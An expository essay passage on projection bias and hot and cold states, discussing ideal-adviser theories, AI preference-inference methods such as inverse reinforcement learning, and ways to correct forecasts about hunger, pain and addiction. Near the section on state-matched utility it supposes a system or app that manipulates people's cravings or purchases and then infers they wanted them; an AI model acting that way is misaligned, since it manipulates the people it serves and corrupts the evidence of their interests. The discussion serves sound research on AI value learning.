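Sobel compared idealised reflection to a careful test of ice-cream flavours, in which the tasters cleanse their palates and are about equally hungry for each flavour. Equal hunger makes the comparison fair but leaves open how hungry they should be. Tasters choosing a snack for ten at night should be as hungry as the planner will be then, while tasters judging how bad the next morning will be should feel as the planner will feel in the morning. A single adviser therefore has to combine knowledge from different states.

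### Can one adviser know all of it?

Sobel himself had doubted this in a 1994 paper. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay about designing AI systems to act on what people would want if they were better informed, sets out his objections. If an adviser lives through several possible lives in turn, the earlier ones will affect how the later ones feel. Sobel gave the example of someone who has already kissed many people and so can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like. He considered letting the adviser forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering everything at once is unlike living any of those lives, so the adviser might still judge them badly, or even go mad.

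Sobel also pointed out that an informed person's outlook changes over time, so there will be many ideal advisers, and they may disagree. If eating the crisps makes the next morning worse by 4, our planner, even when fully informed, will prefer the apple when choosing after lunch and the crisps when choosing at ten, because the planner is hungry at ten and gives the morning half its weight. A defender can reply that an ideal adviser would weigh the two times equally, but that reply relies on Sidgwick's principle about time rather than on more information.

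Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised the problem for whole lives. People imagine a "birds-eye point of view" on every life open to them. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrated her objection with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, one normally has to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

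Rosati also doubted that such an adviser would have any authority. A person who lacks empathy may not care what their empathetic adviser wants for them, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it. She proposed asking instead what would matter to a person under "ordinary optimal conditions". Norlin noted that these include freedom from emotional distress. Since a person who is free from distress is calm, her proposal brings back the original problem about hot states.

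The objections are weaker when the planner is judging an evening's hunger than when judging a whole life. Hunger doesn't give the planner a different character, and the planner has been both hungry and full thousands of times. A first labour is more like Sobel's example of a first kiss, because the planner hasn't experienced it before. Long addiction is closer to Rosati's problem, since it may alter for years what a person cares about.

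Three kinds of answer seem most promising. The simplest is to lower the standard the adviser must meet. Norlin suggested that an adviser might know everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. Fumagalli defends welfare judgements based on informed preferences, which need accurate information and careful thought, but abandons those based on ideal preferences, which need complete information and unlimited mental ability. *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's 1994 paper, reports a similar reply, that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. A lower standard works well for crisps, since the adviser needs to know only that they will be worth about 10. But someone has to decide how much information is enough. If hearing the usual figures is enough, the woman who can't imagine labour pain already counts as informed.

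Another answer is to use several advisers. In the "parliamentary" model in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, many versions of a person vote and bargain over what to do, so no single version has to hold every experience at once. *The View from Manywhere* similarly bases judgements about what people ought to do on a confrontation between their different selves. The planner's parliament would give seats to both the hungry and the full planner. Its verdict would depend on how many seats each got, but idealised reflection was supposed to settle how much weight each should have.

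The third answer separates knowing about a state from being moved by it. In a comment on the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had proposed the AI design it discusses, noted that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea. He wanted an adviser to know about that future craving but judge it by his present values, including his concern for his future self, rather than treat its force as a reason to give him the drug. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* makes a related proposal about comparing different people's welfare. An observer who can't fully share another person's point of view can rely instead on sympathy, meaning care and concern.

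This third answer is persuasive for drug cravings, because people can crave a drug intensely without enjoying it much. It is harder to apply to pain, because an adviser who cares about a woman in labour but can't grasp how much it hurts may still advise her badly.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replied to Rosati's doubt about authority that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them, so informed advice that takes those ideals into account need not be alien to them. The unwilling addict, for instance, would recognise advice on how to resist the drug as serving their own goal.

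For ordinary hunger and tiredness, then, idealised reflection is a usable standard if we don't require a perfect forecast. But the judgement it supports is hypothetical, and the planner's actual choice after lunch doesn't gain the same authority just because they reflected on it. That choice is evidence of what a better-informed planner would choose, and it is weakest on how good the crisps would be, since the planner was misinformed about that.

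### When the final judgement is a calm one

Kanwal and Tran's proposal for AI systems depends on choosing a moment of judgement. They argue that people's preferences change as they use an AI system, partly because of the system, so developers should govern how preferences change instead of treating them as fixed. The system tries to improve the person's experienced well-being over a whole trajectory, τ. This is the full sequence of events, beliefs, preferences and actions up to a final time T. But it may use only policies that meet certain constraints, one of which is reflective endorsement:

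D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here θ_T is the person's preferences at time T, and D_refl is how dissatisfied they would be with the whole trajectory, given those preferences. Dissatisfaction is high if they would rather have had some readily available alternative. D_refl must stay within a tolerance, ε_refl. Kanwal and Tran included this constraint because people may later regret what pleased them at the time or approve of what felt burdensome. Endorsement is necessary but not sufficient, since a policy must also meet the other constraints.

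Suppose the planner asks an assistant for crisps at ten o'clock, the assistant orders them, and T is the next morning. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, so let it be how much more the planner, looking back, values the apple than the crisps, and let the tolerance be 0.5. If the crisps make the next morning worse by 1, ordering them was still right, because they were worth 9 overall and the apple 7. But people who aren't hungry underestimate past hunger as well as future hunger. If the planner's memory understates the crisps' value as much as the forecast did, they now seem to have been worth 6.8 − 1 = 5.8. The planner's dissatisfaction is then 7 − 5.8 = 1.2, which exceeds the tolerance, so the constraint rules out the better snack and would have allowed the apple.

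Moving T to ten o'clock, when the planner is still hungry, creates the opposite problem. If the crisps' downside is 4, the apple is better, 7 to 6, but the hungry planner rates the crisps higher, 8 to 7. Their dissatisfaction with an apple would be 1, so the constraint would rule out the apple and allow the crisps.

Calm final states will be common unless designers deliberately avoid them, because most hot states last for minutes or hours, while Kanwal and Tran are concerned with influence over much longer periods. In Christensen-Szalanski's study, women's preferences had moved back towards avoiding anaesthesia a month after giving birth. An assistant that helped a woman get the epidural she asked for during labour could therefore fail the constraint if T came a month later, even if the epidural had spared her a great deal of pain.

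Kanwal and Tran describe research by Carroll and colleagues finding that existing ways of training AI systems each favour a particular moment. Recommender systems, for example, favour immediate engagement. A fixed T also favours a particular moment. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that endorsement depends on when the person gives it, and say they chose a fixed time for simplicity.

Kanwal and Tran's other constraints don't remove the problem. One forbids policies expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It covers factual error but not moral disagreement, much like the test for telling a mistake from a priority. But they define the relevant beliefs as beliefs about the world and the person's circumstances, and treat preferences separately, so a false belief about how hunger will change one's own preferences doesn't clearly fall under the constraint.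 If designers extended it to such beliefs, they would have to count only the error that the assistant added, because people become worse at judging hunger as they eat lunch and fill up, even if the assistant does nothing.

Kanwal and Tran also mention that a system could require endorsement over a period of time instead of at a single moment. A period that covered both the evening and the next morning would include the hungry planner's view. But if the planner had to endorse the choice throughout, neither snack would pass when the crisps cost 4, because the hungry planner would object to the apple and the calm planner to the crisps. Averaging over the period would avoid the deadlock, but the calm judgement would usually win simply because there are many more calm hours than hungry ones.

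## Inferring interests from choices made in both states

An assistant could record what the planner orders after lunch and at ten o'clock, then work out which values and errors would explain both choices, rather than rely on one final verdict. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of task inverse reinforcement learning, or inverse planning. Ordinary planning uses a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome, to work out what to do, whereas inverse planning infers the reward function that best explains what a person did.

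To do this, a system needs an assumption about how people get from what they value to what they do. The usual one is that people choose well apart from random slips:

P(a) ∝ exp(λ · V(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, V(a) is the value of that action to them, and λ measures how reliably they pick the best action. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high λ they almost always pick the best action. Researchers call a person who chooses this way noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational".

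Treating people's mistakes as random noise works if the mistakes cancel out, but an impulsive person makes the same mistake again and again. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes random mistakes would take each cigarette as further evidence that this person prefers smoking. It might also predict the next cigarette very well, so accurate predictions don't show that a model has correctly inferred what someone values.

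### The method of Evans and colleagues

Evans and colleagues kept the noisy choice rule but allowed for people who have false beliefs or whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. In their model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the strength of discounting. This is hyperbolic discounting, which is closely related to the β model of present bias.

The model also has to specify how people expect to weigh their options in the future. A naive planner expects to weigh them as they do now, while a sophisticated planner knows that a temptation will weigh more once it is close, and plans around it.

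In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrated the difference with a gym membership. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With k at 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining seems worthwhile. At the gym, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The naive planner joins and then goes home, while the sophisticated planner foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate added a "resolute" planner, who joins and exercises because they stick to their original preferences.

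The method of Evans and colleagues then works as follows:

1. Describe a possible person by their utilities, their beliefs, their values of k and λ, and whether they discount at all and, if so, naively or with sophistication. Call the whole combination θ.
2. Give each combination a prior probability. Evans and colleagues spread this evenly over a limited range of values.
3. Calculate how likely a person of each kind would be to take the actions observed.
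4. Multiply the two, so that P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ).

This gives a probability for every combination instead of a single answer, which is useful when several explanations fit.

Evans and colleagues tried the method on simulated people looking for lunch. One of them, Alice, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop and she goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so she would probably have gone there if she had wanted doughnuts all along. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them at close range.

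Beth goes to the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting shop. A noisily rational model can only explain her detour as a mistake, whereas this one can explain it as sophisticated planning. If her route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed, and the model allows for both explanations.

### Comparing the model with human judges

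To test whether such inferences are reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same behaviour. A group of 120 people, who knew that the agent had gone to the café before and was well informed, rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Smaller groups without this background wrote their own explanations, which more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. The model and the judges agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation.

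In another test, the agent ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour to get there. A model that assumes the agent is consistent over time infers a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges said it did.

The 54 per cent agreement is indistinguishable from an even split, because the standard error with 50 judges is about 7 percentage points. The judges clearly did more than count visits, but they did not settle on the café.

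Agreement with human judges is also a doubtful standard for hot states. The judges were presumably calm as they looked at diagrams, so they may have underrated the influence of hunger. A model could match their judgements by making the same error. Evans and colleagues said that finding another standard was a priority for future work.

### Adding projection bias

Alice misjudges what she will choose, but she knows how much she will enjoy each meal. To include projection bias, a system could replace each future utility in the model with the forecast the person would make from their present state. It would then need to record that state at each choice and estimate α along with the other unknowns.

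In this invented example, an indulgence tonight is worth 8 to someone in a hot state and would be worth 2 if they were calm. It causes a loss of 7 tomorrow, when they will be calm, but in the hot state that loss looks like only 3. The example sets α at 0.4 and leaves out present bias, so only the forecasts are wrong.

When calm, the person forecasts the indulgence at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 and judges the cost correctly. When hot, they know the indulgence is worth 8 but forecast the cost at 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4. The state-matched total uses each outcome's value in the state in which the person will experience it. The last column repeats the calculation with a cost of 9.

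| Judgement | Cost of 7 | Cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5.6 − 7 = −1.4 (refuse) | 5.6 − 9 = −3.4 (refuse) |
| Hot | 8 − 5.4 = +2.6 (accept) | 8 − 6.6 = +1.4 (accept) |
| State-matched total | 8 − 7 = +1 | 8 − 9 = −1 |

By the state-matched standard, the hot judgement is right when the cost is 7 and the calm one when it is 9. But in both cases the person refuses when calm and accepts when hot, as they would at any cost between 5.6 and about 11.3. Someone who saw only these two choices couldn't tell whether the cost was below 8, where the indulgence is worth having, or above it.

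A noisily rational model that ignores the person's state does worse, because its estimate depends on when the choices were recorded. Let λ be 1. If the cost is 7 and nine in ten of the recorded choices are calm ones, the person accepts about 27 per cent of the time, and the model infers that the indulgence is worth −1.0 when it is worth +1. If the cost is 9 and nine in ten choices are hot ones, the person accepts about 73 per cent of the time, and the model infers +1.0 when the true value is −1. A food-delivery app that people mostly open when they are hungry could make the second mistake about many of its users.

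### Correcting a forecast

If a system knows α and has a calm person's forecast, it can rearrange the projection-bias formula to recover the value in the hot state:

u(hot) = (forecast − α · u(calm)) / (1 − α)

In the example, this gives (5.6 − 0.4 × 2) / 0.6 = 8, the correct value. The same formula with the states exchanged corrects the hot forecast of tomorrow's cost to (5.4 − 0.4 × 3) / 0.6 = 7.

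Nobody knows a particular person's α, so the next table shows what happens if α is really 0.4 but the system uses another value.

| α used in the correction | Estimated value of the indulgence | Total if the cost is 7 | Total if the cost is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.1 | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | +2.2 | +0.2 |

With a cost of 9, a bad choice looks worthwhile if α is above about 0.49, and only slightly worthwhile at 0.5. With a cost of 7, the threshold is 0.28, and below that the system would advise against an indulgence worth having. Existing evidence can't rule out errors of this size, because the estimates from catalogue orders and the Amsterdam snack study are imprecise and describe groups of people.

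The correction also multiplies noise in the forecast by 1/(1 − α). If a person carelessly says 6.6 instead of 5.6, the estimate rises by 1.7 when α is 0.4, by 2 when α is 0.5 and by 5 when α is 0.8. The correction is therefore least reliable when α is high, which is also when forecasts need the most correction. Averaging several forecasts would reduce this noise but would not fix a wrong α. A system that keeps a range of values for α, as the method of Evans and colleagues would, can at least report when its estimate is too uncertain to settle a decision.

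Judgements from both states can make the answer less dependent on α. In the example, the true total always lies between the calm and hot totals, since the calm person undervalues the indulgence and the hot person underestimates its cost. When the cost is 9, the hot state changes the apparent value of the pleasure and of the cost by the same amount, 6. If α is also the same in both states, the true total is exactly halfway between the two judgements: (−3.4 + 1.4) / 2 = −1. Using this shortcut takes more than a yes-or-no choice from each state. A system also has to know how strongly the person favours or opposes the indulgence in each state, for instance from what they would pay, and how much the state changes each value.

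In *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, Kaufmann takes projection bias to concern immediate feelings, such as how unpleasant an hour of work will be, and not overall judgements about whether to do something. The correction therefore applies to the forecast of 5.6 but not to the calm total of −1.4. Kaufmann also discusses research suggesting that people credit a good with enjoyment that came from their state at the time. Someone who first ate a snack when ravenous may remember it as delicious, in which case their estimate of its value when calm will be too high.

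### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

The correction assumes that the error is projection bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could learn without any such assumption. They modelled a person as a reward function, which covers everything the person values, and a "planner", which covers all the person's reasoning and biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. They showed that every reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

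Some of these explanations are absurd. The person eating crisps at ten o'clock might value nothing and act out of fixed habit. They might be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do at each moment, including refusing crisps after lunch. Or they might hate everything they do and always choose the worst option. More observation can't rule these out, because each fits everything the person would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann also drew on an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

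Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The absurd explanations are short because each adds only a brief rule to a description of the behaviour, while a realistic one has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. Reversing both an explanation's planner and its reward function produces another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything.

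They argued, but did not prove, that realistic explanations are more complex, and program length depends partly on the programming language. But the example above shows that a much weaker version of the problem remains even when the system is given the kind of bias and its exact strength, because costs of 7 and 9 lead to the same two choices.

Skalse and Abate proved a related result about people who discount hyperbolically. Even if a system is given how a person discounts and exactly how often they would take each action, this generally doesn't determine what they ought to do if they discounted differently. Suppose someone gives the next morning half its weight. At ten o'clock, crisps that bring a pleasure of 10 and a harm of 1 the next morning are worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 to them. Crisps that bring a pleasure of 13.5 and a harm of 8 are also worth 13.5 − 4 = 9.5, so the person will choose either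 kind equally often over an apple worth 7. With the next morning at full weight, the first crisps are worth 9 and the second only 5.5, less than the apple.

People do judge each other's preferences every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They compared this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Such assumptions can vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cited research in which people from different cultures explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their views about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

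### Assumptions and data that narrow the possibilities

The most useful data for estimating α come from comparisons like the one in Amsterdam, in which people choose from the same future snacks while hungry or full. Varying the delay while keeping the person's state the same helps estimate present bias. An assistant could look for such comparisons in a person's history. It would still have to assume that hunger today doesn't affect what a snack will be worth next week. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

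Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, tried to estimate projection bias from purchase records. Their model concerns shoppers who want one item and can also buy it in a discounted bundle, and it gives each shopper a separate bias parameter. They pointed out that few researchers have estimated the parameters of the usual linear formula. They reported a better balance of precision and recall than earlier methods. This measures how well the model predicts purchases, but it can't show whether shoppers were glad of them. One of the model's stated purposes is to help sellers design bundles.

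Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a system to imitate the planning process. This could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the system's approximate planner introduced errors that far outweighed the gain. Shah's team recommended combining data with what psychologists know about bias.

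In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the person, using many examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. On a simulated task of picking up an object and moving it, the network was given only gestures towards the goal. A robot trained on the rewards it inferred scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less. The network did almost as well as possible on a test that Shah and colleagues had designed.

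This method avoids the identification problem because someone supplies the answers during training. In a simulation, the programmer knows the rewards. Nobody has a similar list of what crisps are really worth to hungry people, and anyone who compiled one from choices would again have to decide which choices to trust. Ratings that people give while eating would be better, though a rating is not quite the same as welfare. The method also requires people to behave the same way when the system is used as they did in training, so a system trained mostly on calm people might fail with hungry ones.

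Biases sometimes reveal preferences that a rational person's choices would not. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, describes someone who must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person would stay away whichever reward they preferred, so an observer couldn't learn their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they like more. Beth's detour is similarly informative, because she would have no reason to avoid doughnuts that didn't tempt her.

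Hunger and craving also narrow people's attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, developed a way to infer what someone is failing to notice. In one test, a simulated driver tended to overlook ice on the road. A standard method, which assumes that drivers notice everything, could explain this behaviour only as enjoyment of driving on ice or as random choice, and even its best explanation reproduced the driving badly. The new method recovered the biases of other simulated drivers from the equivalent of about 12 minutes of driving each.

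One could similarly describe a craving as a failure to notice tomorrow's harms. But Banerjee and colleagues assumed that what the drivers valued was already known, and they did not test their system on real people's behaviour. In their simpler simulation, they also found that biases were harder to detect when acting on them would have very bad consequences, because the drivers tended to pay attention in those cases anyway.

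The time people take to choose can help too, because a slow choice often means that the options were close. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) compares estimates based on choices alone with estimates that also use response times. Adding response times made almost 90 of the 100 decision-makers look more patient. If the estimates that include them are more accurate, choices alone make people look slightly more impatient than they are.

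Noisy rationality remains in use despite these alternatives. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, generates data from simulated noisily rational people, each of whom considers some features of a task and ignores the rest. The assumption is convenient and often good enough for teaching a robot arm, but it can be badly wrong for a person whose errors depend on their state. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, in some settings, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the rewards that a system infers.

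### Whether state-matched utility is the right target

Even a system that estimated every number correctly would need a rule for judging the person's interests from them. The example counted the indulgence as good for the person when the state-matched total was above zero. That rule is also a normative assumption, and people can reasonably reject it.

Suppose the indulgence is a drug and the person is Frankfurt's unwilling addict. At a cost of 7, the total of +1 favours taking the drug, although the addict wants above all not to be ruled by the craving. Someone who bases interests on reflective endorsement could accept every number in the table and still say that the addict should refuse. The value of 8 also may not measure enjoyment. If a system inferred it from how hard the addict tried to get the drug, it may have measured "wanting" without liking. Adding tonight's pleasure to tomorrow's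 cost at equal weight also relies on Sidgwick's principle about time.

The standard has a further problem when a system can change what people want, which was Kanwal and Tran's concern. In the example, the indulgence is worth 2 − 7 = −5 to someone who stays calm, so they do best to go without, for a total of 0. If an app shows them pictures of food until they crave it and then sells it to them, the total becomes +1, so by this standard the app has made them better off.

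Counting the craving's own unpleasantness might bring the total back below zero, but not for a mild or pleasant appetite. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same danger in advertising, where a system might manipulate people into buying a product and then infer that they really like it. To rule this out, designers need a separate judgement about which ways of changing a person's state are acceptable, and they can't get that judgement from a record of the person's choices.

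## Ways to correct a calm forecast

Correcting a forecast by formula requires the person's α, and nobody can yet estimate α precisely for an individual. Other remedies are meant to improve the person's initial forecast by changing the question or what they know and feel when they answer it.

### Asking about particular situations

Whether a pregnant woman wants an epidural depends both on how painful she expects labour to be and on how much she minds pain. Tan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2022), in *Factors associated with women’s preferences for labor epidural analgesia in Singapore*, surveyed 250 women before they went into labour. Of these, 129 wanted an epidural, 58 did not and 63 were unsure. About 74 per cent of those who wanted one expected the pushing stage of labour to last at least an hour, compared with 44 per cent of those who did not want one. Their plans may have rested partly on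 guesses about how labour would go. Planning to have an epidural could also have led women to expect a longer pushing stage, since most of those surveyed thought an epidural would lengthen it.

A discrete choice experiment separates expectations from preferences. Researchers describe imaginary options by a few attributes, such as how much pain remains and how likely a side effect is. They vary the level of each attribute across the options and ask people to choose between them repeatedly. The researchers infer how much pain matters to people from the trade-offs they make, rather than asking them directly. *Women's preferences and mode of delivery in public and private hospitals* explains that this method lets researchers estimate the relative importance of attributes that people consider together.

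The method can't measure an attribute that the designers left out. For *Women’s preferences for childbirth experiences in the Republic of Ireland*, researchers spent 12 months on the design and held ten focus groups, five with pregnant women and five with women who had given birth. Including the second five was sensible, because women who have been through labour may mention things that others wouldn't think of.

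Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's choices show that each point of pain on a ten-point scale lowers the value of an option by 0.4, and that an epidural loses a further 2 because of its side effects. The epidural would leave her pain at 2. Her alternative is to breathe a pain-relieving gas, which may or may not work. The noisy choice rule used in inverse planning, with λ at 1, turns these values into a probability:

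P(epidural) = 1 / (1 + exp(V(gas) − V(epidural)))

| Situation | Value of gas | Value of epidural | Chance of choosing the epidural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas leaves pain at 5, calm weight on pain (0.4) | −2.0 | −2.8 | 31% |
| Gas leaves pain at 9, calm weight on pain (0.4) | −3.6 | −2.8 | 69% |
| Gas leaves pain at 9, weight on pain during labour (0.6) | −5.4 | −3.2 | 90% |

Describing a situation accurately in a survey corrects a person's mistake about what may happen, but it doesn't close the empathy gap. A woman who expects the gas to work during labour will probably tell the midwife that she doesn't want an epidural. If she is asked in a survey what she would choose if the gas failed, her answer will show that she would probably change her mind. But she answers while calm, so her answer reflects the weight of 0.4 that she gives pain when she isn't feeling it. If she gives pain a weight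 of 0.6 once she feels it, the survey estimate of her chance of choosing an epidural is 69 per cent, when the real chance is 90 per cent.

*Getting it right with discrete choice experiments* surveyed 248 people in this way as they arrived at hospital to give birth, and compared their answers with medical records. Their answers to a direct question, which relied on what they expected to happen, matched what they did in 58 per cent of cases. Their choices among described scenarios matched in 60 to 71 per cent, depending on the statistical model. When the researchers also accounted for people who had first tried other methods that didn't work, the match rose to 76 or 77 per cent.

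With 248 people, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 3 points, so the weakest model did no better than the direct question, while the strongest probably did better. How good the percentages are also depends on how many people had an epidural. If 60 per cent did, predicting an epidural for everybody would be right 60 per cent of the time. The last improvement comes partly from knowing which methods would fail, which nobody knows in advance. It is still useful, because a woman can make a conditional plan ("no epidural unless the gas fails") and her midwife can follow it. People answered on arrival, so some may already have been having contractions and answered less calmly than a woman planning a month ahead would.

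A high match would also not prove that the scenario answers were better guides to these people's interests. It would show that the answers predicted what people chose in labour, but it would be poor evidence that those choices were good for them.

### Thinking about adaptation

Healthy people who imagine a lasting illness tend to make the opposite error and expect too much misery, so they need a different kind of help. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson found that prompting healthy people to think about adaptation brought their ratings closer to those of patients, but prompting them to think about more than the illness did not. This suggests that these ratings go wrong mainly because people forget that feelings change, and less because they forget the rest of life. Riis and colleagues likewise doubted that focalism, or focusing too narrowly on the illness, explained their dialysis results.

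A forecast that moves closer to patients' ratings is better only if those ratings are accurate. The dialysis patients' estimates of their own mood were close to what the researchers measured, but researchers may not have checked this for other conditions.

A prompt about adaptation may also improve forecasts for the wrong reason. People asked to think about how people get used to things can guess that the researcher expects a more cheerful answer. If the prompt simply made every forecast more cheerful, it would improve forecasts about life on dialysis but worsen forecasts about living with traffic noise, assuming people don't get used to noise. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the same prompt for a condition to which people don't adapt and check whether the forecasts stayed the same.

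Thinking about how people adapt does little to help someone plan a single evening, because hunger at ten o'clock passes before anyone could adapt to it. Smokers who expect to get used to cravings may prepare for them even less than they otherwise would.

### Asking people who are in the situation

A person could ask somebody who is currently hungry, in pain or on dialysis, rather than imagine how it feels. If the healthy people in the dialysis study had given the patients' average mood as their forecast, they would have been more accurate by over a point on a scale from −2 to 2.

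An average may be a poor forecast for someone who differs from it. Suppose the average patient's mood is m and a particular person's would be m + d. Using the average would give a forecast that is wrong by d. If the person imagined their own case instead, they might account for d perfectly but still be wrong by e, the error that healthy people generally make. The average is the better forecast whenever d is smaller than e, ignoring their signs. For dialysis, e is about 1.1, so a person would have to differ from the average patient by more than a point before imagining their own case gave a better forecast. The comparison is closer for the planner's crisps, because people vary a lot in how much they like crisps and already know a lot about their own tastes.

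People may be reluctant to use such reports because they believe they are different from others. In the dancing experiment that Van Boven and colleagues described, people who really faced the performance wanted $53 on average to dance, but thought other people would do it for $19. Those who only imagined the offer said they would want $21 and others would want $13. Similarly, after the September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, people believed they were reacting more intensely than others, and this belief weakened as their emotions subsided. Someone in a hot state may therefore be especially ready to dismiss what others in the same state report.

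The belief is sometimes useful, though, because it can weaken the influence of the forecaster's own state. O'Brien and Ellsworth had people eat salty snacks, with or without water, and then judge what would bother hikers lost in the woods. When the hikers shared the participants' politics, 71 per cent of those without water and 20 per cent of those with it thought thirst would be the greater problem. When the hikers' politics differed, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. Van Boven and colleagues suggested that people treated their own reactions as a poor guide to someone unlike themselves.

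The planner could use the same method and ask what a stranger would want at ten o'clock after a light supper. That might reduce the effect of being full, but it would also ignore what the planner knows about their own tastes. The experiment also doesn't show that judgements giving less weight to thirst were more accurate, since nobody found out what lost hikers actually suffer from.

Reports also have to be made at the right time. Memories of pain are unreliable, so someone planning a birth would do well to rely on what women say during labour about how bad the pain is, and on what mothers say afterwards about how the epidural turned out.

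### Trying a short sample

Another remedy is to produce a little of the hot state before the person decides. In the model of projection bias, the size of the error is

α × (u(c, s) − u(c, s′))

so it shrinks as the present state, s′, comes closer to the future one, s. After lunch, our planner's forecast for the crisps is 3.2 too low. If the planner waits until late afternoon, when crisps would be worth 6, the error falls to 0.4 × (10 − 6) = 1.6, and the forecast rises from 6.8 to 8.4.

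That is enough to improve the choice. The apple is worth 7. If the crisps make the next morning worse by 1, the late-afternoon planner values them at 7.4 and correctly prefers them. If they make it worse by 4, the planner values them at 4.4 and correctly prefers the apple. The planner who decides after lunch chooses the apple in both cases. This assumes that a slightly hungry person can still judge how the crisps will affect the next morning, which becomes less likely as the hunger grows.

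Brief exposure changes people's judgements. Van Boven and colleagues described experiments by Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald on three interrogation techniques, which were exposure to cold, sleep deprivation and solitary confinement. People who were feeling a mild version of the distress, because they were cold, tired or left out by others, were more likely to call the technique torture and say it should be forbidden. The researchers concluded that comfortable people underestimate the pain these techniques cause. That is plausible, but as in the gym survey, the difference alone doesn't show which group was right, and nobody in the experiments endured the actual techniques.

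The effect of a sample may also wear off. In the ice-water experiment, people who had felt the pain while distracted became much more willing within a week to accept it again. A person who takes a sample should probably decide soon afterwards.

A brief sample of an experience can mislead people when the real experience will last. Teachers and charities sometimes ask people to sit in a wheelchair or wear a blindfold for a while so that they will understand disability better. In a 1972 study, people who had spent time in a wheelchair thought more highly of an experimenter who used one, and were more willing to volunteer for a cause connected with disability. But Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven found in 2012 that such simulations increased sympathy and liking for disabled people while also leading participants to judge them as less competent.

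According to Van Boven and colleagues, a few minutes in a blindfold show what it is like to become blind. The wearer bumps into furniture and can't find the door. A person who has been blind for years has learned to avoid the furniture and find the door, and the simulation leaves that learning out. Since the blindfold makes life before adapting more vivid, it is likely to make an already too gloomy forecast gloomier.

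A sample therefore works best for short-lived states, such as hunger, tiredness or stage fright. Someone deciding about a lasting condition would need a sample long enough for adaptation to begin, which is usually impossible to arrange.

### Learning from feedback

Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning tested in 2003 whether people's forecasts improve when they find out each time how wrong they were. The study used trades in mugs and other small objects. Some participants owned an object and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others acted as buyers' agents, who made an offer and could earn money by judging the owners' prices well. Participants did this four times, each time with a randomly chosen person in the other role. The owners' prices stayed about the same, while the agents' offers rose towards them.

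The researchers then closed the market for that object and opened one for a different object of similar value. If the agents had learned that people value things more once they own them, their first offers for the new object should have been close to their last offers for the old one. Instead, the offers fell back to well below what the owners wanted. The agents had apparently learned only how much owners wanted for the first object.

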